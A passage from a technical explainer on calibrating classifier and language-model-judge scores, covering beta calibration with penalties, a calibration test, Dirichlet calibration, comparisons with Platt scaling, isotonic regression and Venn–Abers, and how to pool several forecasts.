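The default C does little harm here. But the same C flattens the curve more when there are fewer labelled examples, because the total log-loss grows with the number of examples while the penalty doesn't.

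Li instead penalises the distance from the identity, which is a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 in the sign convention used here. The penalty is

λ · [½(|a−1| + |b−1| + |c|) + ½((a−1)² + (b−1)² + c²)]

with λ = 0.01. Statisticians call this mixture of absolute and squared distances an elastic net. With few labels, the map stays close to the judge's own scores and departs from them only as evidence accumulates.

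The identity is a good starting point only if the raw scores are roughly right. Judge B always reported 0.9 and was right 70% of the time. Its raw scores had a log-loss of 0.765, compared with 0.611 for a constant forecast of 0.7. For such a judge, a strong pull towards the identity is worse than a strong pull towards a constant. Penalising c is also a problem when positives are rare. Adapting a curve from a base rate of 50% to one of 1% requires lowering c by 4.60, which the penalty makes harder, so c can be left out of the penalty.

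Ordinary software can fit the identity version after a small rearrangement:

ln(p/(1−p)) = ln(s/(1−s)) + c + (a−1) · ln s − (b−1) · ln(1−s)

The first term on the right has no parameters to estimate. Many regression programs accept such a fixed term, called an offset. An ordinary ridge penalty on the two remaining weights then pulls a and b towards 1.

### What the software does by default

*Package 'betacal'*, the original R implementation by Silva Filho and Kull, offers three versions of the curve. The default fits all three parameters, "ab" fixes the midpoint at 0.5, and "am" sets a = b. The package's *beta_predict* clips scores at 10⁻¹⁶ before making predictions. The fit is probably unpenalised, because *cal estimate beta*, which is part of the *probably* package and builds on betacal, reads a field typical of R's standard unpenalised regression. A Python package of the same name, by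 Silva Filho and Perello Nieto, also offers three versions and relies on scikit-learn.

Marinho's R package fits without a penalty, and nestkit sets C to 10¹⁰, which has practically the same effect. In scikit-learn, setting C = np.inf switches the penalty off, but C is deprecated from version 1.10 in favour of alpha, which equals 1/C. Nestkit uses ln(1−s) rather than −ln(1−s) as its second feature, so its second weight is −b.

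The worked example can be used to check any of these programs. An unpenalised fit to its 100 answers should return a = 0.240, b = 0.782 and c = −0.762, although the sign of b may differ. Weights closer to 0 would show that the program had applied a penalty.

### Testing whether a classifier needs calibration

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will get a fitted curve that differs somewhat from the identity, because the labels are random. Kull and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. The test statistic is the area A between the fitted curve and the diagonal:

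A = ∫₀¹ |μ(s) − s| ds

Here μ(s) is the fitted probability for a score of s. To find how large A gets by chance, they simulated perfectly calibrated classifiers. They took n evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, drew each label with the probability given by its score, fitted a beta curve and measured A. They repeated this a million times for a given n to get the distribution of A under perfect calibration.

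A gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive numbers, describes these areas well. Its shape parameter is 4.84 for all but very small datasets, and its scale is 1/√(91n). The mean is the product of the two, so under perfect calibration the average area is 0.051 for n = 100 and 0.016 for n = 1,000. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of an area at least as large as the observed one. The approximation slightly overstates small p-values. At n = 100,000, it gives 0.052 when the simulated value is 0.050, and 0.013 when the simulated value is 0.010.

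For the worked example, the area is 0.113, more than twice the average for 100 examples, and the p-value is about 0.015. This is fairly strong evidence that the judge is miscalibrated.

Kull and colleagues then checked whether the p-value predicts a benefit from calibration. They applied the test to four kinds of classifier on 41 datasets. When the p-value was above 0.135, beta calibration reduced the log-loss only slightly more than half the time. The proportion rose steadily as the p-value fell.

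A high p-value doesn't establish that a classifier is calibrated. With 100 examples, the area must exceed about 0.094 to be significant at the 5% level. An overconfident judge that needs a = b = 0.5, which turns 0.9 into 0.75, has a true area of 0.097, so the test would miss it roughly half the time. The test can also miss a true map that winds around the diagonal.

The area is also a poor measure for rare events, because it reflects differences in probability and ignores ratios. A curve with a = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 0 turns a score of 0.001 into 0.002, which doubles the estimated risk. But its area is only 0.014, less than the average for a perfectly calibrated classifier with 1,000 examples. Diagnostics on the log-odds scale are better at finding such errors. The Python library probcal, which is separate from the R package of the same name, uses them for models of loan default. Its demonstration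 uses simulated loans with a default rate of about 3%, and the raw scores overstate the odds of default by a factor of about two. Beta calibration almost removes this error on a second set of 8,000 loans.

False alarms are also possible, because the gamma distribution assumes evenly spread scores. If a judge gives nearly all its scores between 0.9 and 1, the rest of the curve can enclose a large area by chance. The remedy is to repeat the simulation with the judge's actual scores instead of evenly spaced ones. Kull and colleagues mention this possibility, which takes more computing but no more labels.

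### More than two outcomes

A judge that compares answers A and B may also declare a tie, so each of the three outcomes needs a probability. The simplest extension is one-against-the-rest fitting, which fits one beta curve for "A wins" against everything else, another for "B wins" and a third for "tie". Because these fits are separate, their outputs may not add up to 1. The usual solution is to divide each output by their total. For example, outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, so they become 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

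Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this last step can undo some of the calibration. Suppose the first curve is well calibrated and gives A a probability of 0.6 in two comparisons. If the three outputs add up to 1.1 in one comparison and 0.9 in the other, A ends up with 0.55 in the first and 0.67 in the second. The fitting doesn't ensure that these new probabilities match how often A wins. Marinho also notes in *Package 'calibratr'* that the method doesn't guarantee joint calibration of all the classes.

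Dirichlet calibration, the extension by Kull and colleagues in 2019, fits all classes together. For K classes with scores s₁ to s_K, it computes a number for each class k:

z_k = d_k + W_k1 · ln s₁ + … + W_kK · ln s_K

The calibrated probability of class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. The scores stay unchanged if each W_kk is 1 and all other weights and constants are 0. The weights between different classes let the judge's score for a tie directly affect the probability that A wins. With a separate curve for each class, the tie score can affect that probability only through the final division.

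With two classes, s₁ = s and s₂ = 1−s, and the log-odds z₁ − z₂ give the beta map with a = W₁₁ − W₂₁, b = W₂₂ − W₁₂ and c = d₁ − d₂. The six parameters reduce to three because only differences between classes affect the probabilities. With K classes, K² − 1 parameters remain, which is 8 for the three outcomes A, B and tie, and 99 for ten classes.

A map with this many parameters needs regularisation, and the form of the penalty again matters. Kull and colleagues compared an ordinary L2 penalty with ODIR (off-diagonal and intercept regularisation), which penalises the constants and the weights between different classes. ODIR leaves each W_kk unpenalised, so it doesn't push the map towards a constant. On one neural network, the log-loss was 1.641 without calibration, 1.189 with the L2 penalty and 0.961 with ODIR. Temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, did slightly better at 0.942.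 Over all 14 cases, however, Dirichlet calibration with ODIR had a better average rank among six methods than temperature scaling, 2.93 compared with 3.5. The best method, with an average rank of 1.64, applied the same kind of penalised map to the network's raw outputs before they were converted to probabilities.

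## How beta calibration compares with Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling and isotonic regression are older alternatives to beta calibration. Published comparisons mostly favour beta calibration over Platt scaling, but the size of the advantage depends on which of two different methods called "Platt scaling" an experiment used.

### Platt scaling

John Platt proposed his method around 2000 for support vector machines, whose scores are signed distances and can be any size. The curve is

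p = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(s−m)))

Here m is the score that gets a probability of 0.5, and γ, which is at least 0, sets how steeply the curve rises at that point.

Kull and colleagues derive this curve in the same way as the beta map, but with normal distributions. Suppose the scores of positive cases have mean μ1, those of negative cases have mean μ0, and both have variance σ². The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

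[(s − μ0)² − (s − μ1)²] / 2σ²

Because the variances are equal, the s² terms cancel, leaving γ(s−m), with γ = (μ1 − μ0)/σ² and m = (μ1 + μ0)/2. For example, if the distances average 1.5 for positive cases and −0.5 for negative ones, with a variance of 1 in each class, then γ = 2 and m = 0.5. If the two classes are equally common, a distance of 1.5 has log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88. With unequal variances, an s² term would remain, and the true curve would reverse direction at one end.

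As with beta calibration, only the ratio of the two densities needs the right form, so the scores don't have to be normal.

### Two methods with one name

Most classifiers and judges give a score between 0 and 1 rather than a distance, so Platt's curve can take either the score or its log-odds as input. The log-odds version is beta calibration with a = b, so it includes the identity curve and inverse sigmoids, which the raw-score version does not.

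Platt scaling on raw scores can make good probabilities worse. Suppose a classifier is already perfectly calibrated and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with unlimited labels, the logistic curve with the lowest log-loss has slope γ = 5.2 and midpoint m = 0.5. This curve leaves 0.5 unchanged and moves 0.9 only to 0.89, but it turns 0.01 into 0.07 and 0.99 into 0.93. On the same data, Platt scaling on the log-odds of the scores has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so it changes nothing.

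Platt scaling also corrects overconfidence poorly when it is applied to raw probabilities. In simulations by Silva Filho and colleagues, it barely improved the calibration of an overconfident classifier and made a neural network's calibration worse in several regions. Their survey says that probabilities need to be transformed first, for example into log-odds. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) follows this advice because Platt designed the method for unbounded inputs.

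The two versions of Platt scaling are easy to mix up. In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) define Platt scaling on the score and correctly note that it can't reproduce the identity. But in a footnote they call it the special case of beta calibration with a = b. That can't be right for the formula they give, because beta calibration with a = b = 1 and c = 0 is the identity.

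### Isotonic regression by hand

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Among all non-decreasing functions, it picks the one with the lowest Brier score on the calibration set.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this function. It sorts the examples by score and starts with their labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two into a block and gives the block the average of its labels. It keeps merging until no value is higher than the next.

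Take six answers, of which the second, third and sixth are correct:

| Step | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 0.5 and 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 0.3 to the block | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 0.8 to the block | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last row is the calibration map. A new score of 0.4 gets a probability of 0.5. The scikit-learn version interpolates linearly between steps, so a score of 0.85 gets 0.75.

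Isotonic regression's fitted values depend only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score with its log-odds would leave the last row unchanged, so isotonic regression doesn't have separate versions for scores and log-odds, as Platt scaling does.

Isotonic regression has weaknesses at the ends of the score range and on its flat steps. In the example, a single correct answer gives every score from 0.9 upwards a probability of 1. If a later answer with a score of 0.95 is wrong, the log-loss is infinite. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), which tested calibration methods on 104 two-class datasets, found that isotonic regression performed very badly on log-loss for this reason. A common remedy is to clip the output so that it stays away from 0 and 1. The flat steps also discard information, since answers scored 0.3 and 0.8 get the same probability. Isotonic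 regression can therefore change the AUROC, which a strictly increasing map can't do.

### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction is a variant of isotonic regression that avoids probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. For each new case, it runs isotonic regression twice, once with the case added to the calibration set as a negative and once with it added as a positive. These runs give the case two probabilities, p0 and p1.

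Suppose a seventh answer has a score of 0.95. Labelled as wrong, it merges with the correct answer at 0.9, so p0 = 0.5. Labelled as correct, it gets p1 = 1. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, combine the two numbers as

p = p1/(1 − p0 + p1)

which gives 1/1.5 = 0.67, where plain isotonic regression gave 1. Shaker and Hüllermeier use a slightly different formula, which gives 0.625. The result can never be exactly 0 or 1, because the block behind p1 contains at least one positive label and the block behind p0 at least one negative.

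The gap between p0 and p1 also indicates how uncertain the estimate is. According to Shaker and Hüllermeier, the true probability is guaranteed to lie between the interval's endpoints when they are averaged over many random calibration sets, so a particular interval can miss it. Manokhin and Grønhaug make a stronger, less careful claim, that the interval is guaranteed to contain the true probability.

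### Four maps for the same 100 answers

In the previous section's worked example, the judge gave each of four scores 25 times. This table adds the other methods and also applies each map to 0.01 and 0.99, two scores the judge never gave.

| Map | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | Log-loss on the 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | – | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.72 | – | – |
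| Platt scaling on the score | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.607 |
| Platt scaling on the log-odds | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.609 |
| Beta calibration | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.607 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.606 |

Between 0.1 and 0.9 the four maps nearly agree, and their log-losses are almost equal. At a score of 0.99, their outputs range from 0.72 to 0.94. No labelled example scored above 0.9, so the data can't show which output is right, and each one depends on the assumptions of its method. A score of 0.99 is only slightly higher than 0.9, but its odds are eleven times as high. The choice of method therefore matters most for very high and very low scores, and log-loss is the measure most sensitive to that choice.

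### The 2017 experiments

The original evidence for beta calibration comes from its inventors, Kull and colleagues, who used 41 public datasets of 96 to 101,500 cases. In datasets with more than two classes, they treated the largest class as positive and the rest as negative. They trained seven classifiers: naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network and two versions of Adaboost. For each test, they repeated 5-fold cross-validation ten times, with Platt's three-way split inside each training set. Platt scaling took the score itself as its input.

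They published full log-loss results for the original version of Adaboost, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. For each dataset they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 4, then averaged the ranks:

| Method | Mean rank on log-loss |
|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 1.27 |
| Platt scaling on the score | 2.41 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.12 |
| No correction | 3.20 |

Beta calibration performed best on 32 of the 41 datasets. It did worse than no correction on only one dataset, compared with 14 for Platt scaling. On the landsat-satellite data, for example, the log-loss was 0.041 without correction, 0.040 with beta calibration and 0.053 with Platt scaling. The gains were largest where Adaboost was most overconfident. On the sonar data, which has 208 cases, beta calibration cut the log-loss from 0.941 to 0.404, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.440.

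Results for the other classifiers were more mixed. Beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling for naive Bayes, logistic regression, the neural network and the original Adaboost. It only tied with Platt scaling for the support vector machine and the scikit-learn version of Adaboost, which both pull their scores towards 0.5, the distortion that a logistic curve can correct. Kull and colleagues don't list random forests among the significant wins either. Compared with isotonic regression, beta calibration had better log-loss but about the same Brier score. Isotonic regression's occasional probabilities of 0 and 1 would explain this difference. No method was ever significantly better than beta calibration.

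The experiments also included beta calibration with a = b, which amounts to Platt scaling on the log-odds. The reported result for this comparison is weaker. For every classifier, the three-parameter version was either the best or not significantly worse than the best. The large advantage in the table above is therefore over Platt scaling on raw scores.

Isotonic regression did relatively better on larger datasets with some classifiers. Kull and colleagues correlated each method's log-loss rank with dataset size, so a negative correlation means the method ranked better on larger datasets. For isotonic regression, the correlation was between −0.46 and −0.56 with four classifiers, but close to zero with the random forest and both versions of Adaboost. For beta calibration, it stayed between −0.27 and 0.19.

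### The 2026 TabArena study

Manokhin and Grønhaug ran a larger and more independent test with newer models. They applied five calibration methods to 21 classifiers on 30 two-class tasks from TabArena, a curated collection of real tabular datasets. The classifiers ranged from a constant forecast of the base rate to CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabICL, a pretrained neural network for tables. Their formula for Platt scaling takes the uncorrected score as its input.

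| Method | Mean change in log-loss | Share of cases with lower log-loss | Mean change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.17% | 63.2% | −4.14% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.91% |
| Platt scaling | −9.75% | 49.8% | not reported in the text |
| Isotonic regression | slight increase | not reported in the text | −3.74% |

Beta calibration helped most often. Venn–Abers had a slightly larger mean gain because it made results much worse less often and produced a few more very large improvements. Platt scaling helped in only about half of the cases, so its mean gain must come from a minority of badly calibrated classifiers. Isotonic regression again did well on the Brier score and badly on log-loss. The fifth method, Pearsonify, made log-loss much worse. The study has no significance tests, so the gap of half a percentage point between Venn–Abers and beta calibration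 is weak evidence of a real difference. Venn–Abers more than doubled the computing time for new predictions, while beta calibration left it almost unchanged.

These averages combine very different results for different classifiers. Calibration usually helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple classical method, and usually hurt CatBoost. Three strong models, CatBoost, TabICL and the Explainable Boosting Machine, ranked ahead of their own calibrated versions on log-loss. However, TabPFN, a pretrained network like TabICL, did better with beta calibration.

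Manokhin and Grønhaug offer no theoretical explanation for this pattern, but part of it is easy to understand. A strong model trained to minimise log-loss may have little miscalibration left to correct. In that case, a map fitted to a limited number of labels adds random error while correcting almost nothing. Raw-score Platt scaling also distorts scores that are already calibrated, because it cannot produce the identity curve that would leave them unchanged.

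The study's design also puts calibration at a disadvantage. Manokhin and Grønhaug held back part of the training data to fit each calibration map, while the uncalibrated model trained on all of it. Suppose CatBoost has a log-loss of 0.300 when trained on all the data, 0.310 when trained on the reduced set, and 0.305 after calibration. Calibration improved the model trained on less data, but the comparison shows it making log-loss worse by 0.005. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of training on less data. The comparison is still relevant to someone with a fixed number of labels, who would also have to take calibration data from the training set. For an off-the-shelf judge, which loses no training data to calibration, the study probably understates the benefit.

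One way to lessen this drawback is to pool the held-out scores from cross-fitting, as *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* does with eight folds. Random forests offer a built-in alternative. Each tree trains on a random sample that leaves some cases out, so the trees that were not trained on a case can score it for the calibration set. In tests by Shaker and Hüllermeier, beta calibration, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all had a better log-loss with these scores than with a separate calibration set.

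### Where beta calibration did worse

The least favourable results for beta calibration also come from Shaker and Hüllermeier, who tested random forests on 30 datasets with 130 to 14,980 cases. They used ten-fold cross-validation, with one fold for calibration. These are some of the mean log-loss ranks among ten options:

| Option | Mean rank on log-loss |
|---|---|
| Larger forest, no correction | 3.33 |
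| Platt scaling on the score | 3.47 |
| Tuned forest, no correction | 3.80 |
| Venn–Abers | 4.73 |
| Default forest, no correction | 5.97 |
| Beta calibration | 6.13 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.23 |

Platt scaling had a lower log-loss than beta calibration on 25 of the 30 datasets. The five exceptions all had more than 1,200 cases, so a shortage of labels partly explains beta calibration's higher log-loss on the others. The smallest dataset left 13 cases for calibration, with only about one from the rarer class. Beta calibration had a log-loss of 1.23 there, compared with 0.34 for Platt scaling.

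But some of the larger datasets show the same pattern, probably because of how the methods handle extreme scores. On the phoneme data, which has 5,404 cases, Platt scaling and beta calibration had the same Brier score, 0.070, but log-losses of 0.237 and 0.258. This gap suggests that beta calibration made a few very confident errors. A random forest gives a score of exactly 0 when all its trees vote for the negative class, and a beta curve with a above 0 keeps that score at or near 0. If the case is actually positive, it adds 18.4 to the total log-loss with a = 0.5, c = 0 and clipping at 10⁻¹⁶. The same error would add only 2.7 with the raw-score logistic curve fitted earlier to calibrated scores, because that curve never goes below 0.07.

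Shaker and Hüllermeier's results with the Laplace correction also fit this explanation. The correction adds one imaginary case of each class to every leaf of a tree, which keeps the tree's estimates away from 0 and 1. It significantly improved log-loss after beta calibration but not after Platt scaling. Someone who calibrates a random forest, or a judge that often reports certainty, should therefore clip the scores to stay farther than 10⁻¹⁶ from 0 and 1.

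Beta calibration did better in their simulations. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could measure squared error against them, and they varied the calibration set from 2% to 100% the size of the training set. Beta calibration reached a stable low error with fewer labels than Platt scaling, Venn–Abers or isotonic regression. Isotonic regression performed poorly with few labels but well with many. Even with the largest calibration set, no calibration method matched a well-tuned, uncalibrated forest.

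### Tests with Platt scaling on the log-odds

Two 2026 studies compare beta calibration with Platt scaling on the log-odds. One, *CalArena*, is a large benchmark that counts how often each method beats the others. On tabular data, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected model, though beta calibration was one of three methods slightly ahead of the rest. On image classifiers, where calibration clearly helped, Platt scaling on the log-odds came first. Across all two-class benchmarks, the top three were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration.

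*CalArena* also found that Venn–Abers barely improved on the uncorrected model for tabular data, although it had the largest mean gain in the TabArena study. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a count of wins counts every improvement equally, while a mean percentage change depends heavily on the largest ones.

The other study, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026), concerns programs that decide whether each pixel of an image belongs to an object. Isotonic regression, beta calibration and Platt scaling performed similarly on most of the nine datasets. A simpler method did better than all three. It divides the pixels into bins of equal count and uses each bin's observed share of positives as the forecast. The measure of success was the gap between forecast and observed share within bins, which suits this method. Each image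 also supplies thousands of labelled pixels, so there is less need to assume a curve.

| Study | Input to Platt scaling | Beta calibration compared with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Kull and colleagues | Score | Better for four of seven classifiers, no significant difference for the rest |
| Manokhin and Grønhaug | Score | Larger mean gain, and helped more often |
| Shaker and Hüllermeier | Score | Worse on log-loss |
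| *CalArena* | Log-odds | About level |
| Viti and Holler | Log-odds | Similar on most datasets |

Beta calibration clearly outperformed Platt scaling only when Platt scaling was fitted to raw scores. Compared with Platt scaling fitted to log-odds, beta calibration's third parameter seems to add little on average, though it can still matter for a classifier whose low and high scores need different corrections.

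*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) instead recommends isotonic regression, of the two older methods, for most purposes. On synthetic data, isotonic regression beat Platt scaling in 18 of 20 conditions, and its ECE was 22% lower on average. This is compatible with its poor log-loss elsewhere, because ECE penalises a wrong prediction made with certainty much less than log-loss does.

### Which method to use

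With about 100 labels or fewer, Platt scaling on the log-odds is a sensible default. The 100 labels in the worked example were enough to estimate one slope but hardly two. With 1,000 labels of the same kind, the standard errors of a and b would fall from 0.54 to about 0.17, which is small enough to detect a substantial difference between them, so beta calibration is then the better choice. With fewer labels, a penalty that pulls the fit towards the identity is a reasonable compromise.

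Isotonic regression needs more labels than Platt scaling or beta calibration because it estimates each step separately. For a step with a true probability of 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of 0.09 with 25 labels and 0.02 with 400, so a map with ten steps of the higher precision needs about 4,000 labels. Venn–Abers is usually preferable to plain isotonic regression when log-loss matters and the extra computing time is acceptable.

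The kind of distortion matters too:

| Distortion | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too close to 0.5 | Any of them | All can produce a sigmoid |
| Scores too extreme at both ends | Platt scaling on the log-odds | Needs an inverse sigmoid |
| Low and high scores need different corrections | Beta calibration | Needs a and b to differ |
| Errors remain common even at a score of 1 | Venn–Abers or isotonic regression | A beta curve with b above 0 sends 1 to 1 |
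| Over- and underconfidence alternate along the scale | Venn–Abers or isotonic regression, with many labels | No curve with two or three parameters fits |
| Higher scores sometimes mean lower probabilities | Fixed bins, with many labels | The other methods never let the curve fall |

A strong modern classifier may do best with no correction. Comparing its log-loss with and without correction on fresh labelled cases is the way to find out.

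## Combining classifiers: calibrate before pooling, after it, or both

When several classifiers or judges score the same case, we can average their probabilities to get a single one, but the average is generally uncalibrated even if each one was calibrated first. A calibration map fitted after pooling can correct the average, but it can't restore information that averaging discarded.

### Averaging probabilities and adding log-odds

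The linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

p = w₁·p₁ + … + w_K·p_K

Here K is the number of members, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The log-odds pool adds up evidence instead. A calibrated forecast p_k already includes the base rate π, so the evidence it contributes is the difference between its log-odds and those of the base rate. Writing L(p) for ln(p/(1−p)), the pool is

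L(p) = L(π) + [L(p₁) − L(π)] + … + [L(p_K) − L(π)]

Averaging two models' probabilities is exactly right when one of the models is correct, each is equally likely to be the correct one, and nothing about the case indicates which. If the models give 0.9 and 0.5, the right probability is then 0.7. Adding log-odds is exactly right when the models have separate evidence that is independent among positive cases and among negative cases.

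The two rules can give very different probabilities. If the base rate is 0.5 and two independent calibrated judges each give an answer a 0.7 chance of being correct, the average is 0.7, the same as with one judge. But each judge's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so the combined odds are (7/3)² = 5.44 and the right probability is 0.845. A linear pool can't produce this number, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

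Evidence can seem independent and still fail the log-odds pool's independence condition. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give a model that covers the following case. For a new type of loan, every default rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Two analysts have each seen two different loans of this type, and all four defaulted. Each analyst gives the next loan a 3/4 chance of default, while someone who had seen all four loans would say 5/6, or about 0.83. The average of the two forecasts, 0.75, is too low, and the log-odds pool gives 0.9, which is too high. The log-odds pool needs the loans to be independent once the fate of the next loan is known, but they are independent only once the default rate is known.

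Averaging log-odds is a compromise between the two pools. It is correct when all K members use the same evidence, as with the copied inputs in the naive Bayes example. In general, the members' summed evidence should be multiplied by a factor between 1/K, for identical evidence, and 1, for independent evidence.

### Why the base rate has to come out

Leaving L(π) out of the formula causes large errors unless the base rate is 0.5, where L(π) is zero and the omission has no effect.

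Suppose only 20% of answers are correct, and two independent calibrated judges each give an answer a probability of 0.5. Each judgment raises the odds that the answer is correct from 0.25 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 4. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 16, to 4, so the right probability is 0.8. Adding the raw log-odds of the two forecasts instead gives a probability of 0.5, because both are zero.

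The raw sum is wrong because each forecast includes the base rate's log-odds of −1.39, so the sum counts them twice. Subtracting them once gives 0 + 0 + 1.39 = 1.39, which is a probability of 0.8. With K members, the sum counts the base rate K times and the correction subtracts it K−1 times. Lichtendahl and colleagues derive a general formula with the same term. If the forecasts' log-odds have weights v₁ to v_K, the base rate's weight is 1 minus their total, so a plain average of log-odds, whose weights total 1, needs no correction.

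The base rate also determines what it means to make a forecast more extreme. Many aggregation methods "extremize" an average, usually by pushing it away from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues instead measure extremeness from the base rate. In Phoenix, where they put the daily chance of rain at about 10%, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%.

Pushing away from 0.5 can move a forecast in the wrong direction. If the two judges above had both said 0.45, the right answer would be 0.73, but doubling the log-odds of their average gives 0.40. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that this happens when the average is on the wrong side of 0.5, and proposes estimating the prior and using it as the starting point instead of 0.5.

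### An average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

The main result about linear pools is that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated and isn't sharp enough, meaning its probabilities are too close to the base rate (Ranjan and Gneiting, *Combining probability forecasts*, 2010). In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan credit Stephen Hora with proving the similar result for continuous quantities in 2004, and Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with early work on the discrete case in 1995.

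A short proof needs only averages of squares. Let P₁ and P₂ be calibrated forecasts of an outcome Y, and let P = wP₁ + (1−w)P₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1. For any calibrated forecast Q, cases with forecast Q have an average outcome of Q, so E[QY] = E[Q²]. Using this for P₁ and P₂ gives

E[PY] = w·E[P₁²] + (1−w)·E[P₂²]

Expanding the square of P gives

E[P²] = w·E[P₁²] + (1−w)·E[P₂²] − w(1−w)·E[(P₁−P₂)²]

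These two quantities would be equal if P were calibrated, but they differ by D = w(1−w)·E[(P₁−P₂)²], which is positive unless the two forecasts always agree.

The sign of D also shows the direction of the error. P has the right mean, but outcomes tend to be above P when it is high and below P when it is low. The best straight line for predicting Y from P has a slope of 1 + D/Var(P), which is more than 1, so P is too close to its mean overall, though at particular values it may be right or even too far from it.

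Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example with four equally common cases:

| Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both forecasts are calibrated. For example, when forecast 1 is 0.25, the true probability is 0 half the time and 0.5 half the time, which averages to 0.25. But when the average of the two forecasts is 0.25, the event never happens. Here D and Var(P) are both 0.031, and the slope is 2.

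Averaging still helps in this example. Each forecast has a Brier score of 0.188, the average has 0.156, and recalibrating the average with a map that sends 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 0, 0.5 and 1 lowers its score to 0.125. In general, a linear pool's Brier score is lower than the weighted mean of its members' scores by exactly the disagreement D. So the disagreement that makes an average useful also makes it uncalibrated. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) makes a similar point about continuous forecasts: diversity among the components is the usual reason for combining them, but it also makes the pooled distribution too wide.

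Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove a related result about accuracy that also holds for more than two classes. An averaged forecast's confidence in its chosen class can't exceed the members' average confidence in their own choices. Suppose ten classifiers are each right 80% of the time and have an average confidence of 80%. Their averaged forecast has a confidence of at most 80%, so if averaging raises accuracy to 84%, the forecast is underconfident by at least four percentage points.

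These results all assume calibrated members. Raw scores from language-model judges tend to be overconfident. Averaging them helps correct this, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of work, notes that a linear pool can stay overconfident when its members are overconfident and rarely disagree. Without labelled examples, it is therefore hard to tell whether a panel's average should be made more or less extreme.

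### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

p = F(w₁·p₁ + … + w_K·p_K; α, β)

F(s; α, β) is the share of a beta distribution that lies below s. With α = β = 1 it equals s, so the average is unchanged. When α and β are equal and above 1, F is an S-shaped curve that pushes the average away from 0.5. For example, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.784 with α = β = 2 and 0.837 with α = β = 3, which is close to the 0.845 that was right for two independent judges.

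The beta-transformed pool and beta calibration can both adjust scores near 0 and near 1 differently. Beta calibration comes from the ratio of two beta densities, while F is the cumulative distribution function of a single beta distribution. F stretches log-odds by a factor of α near a score of 0 and by a factor of β near 1, much as a and b do in beta calibration. But F has no separate constant like c, so α and β also have to account for any overall shift. Beta calibration is a logistic regression on scores that have already been pooled, whereas α and β are usually fitted together with the pool's weights, which requires a general optimisation program.

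Lichtendahl and colleagues find the symmetric versions of the two curves hard to tell apart on a graph. They compare α = β = 5 with a curve equivalent to beta calibration with a = b = 2.5 and c = 0. At an average of 0.7, the two give 0.901 and 0.893. At 0.9, they give 0.9991 and 0.9959. These values still look alike, but the first leaves less than a quarter as much probability for the other outcome. If that outcome occurs, the log-loss is 7.0 with the first curve and 5.5 with the second.

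*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes the beta-transformed pool as less widely used than plain averaging. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that the method is "flexibly dispersive", which means that some choice of parameters gives the pooled forecast the right amount of spread. A forecast can have the right spread overall and still be wrong at particular values, so the paper's claim that this property ensures the transformed forecast will be calibrated is too strong.

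### Where to put the calibration map

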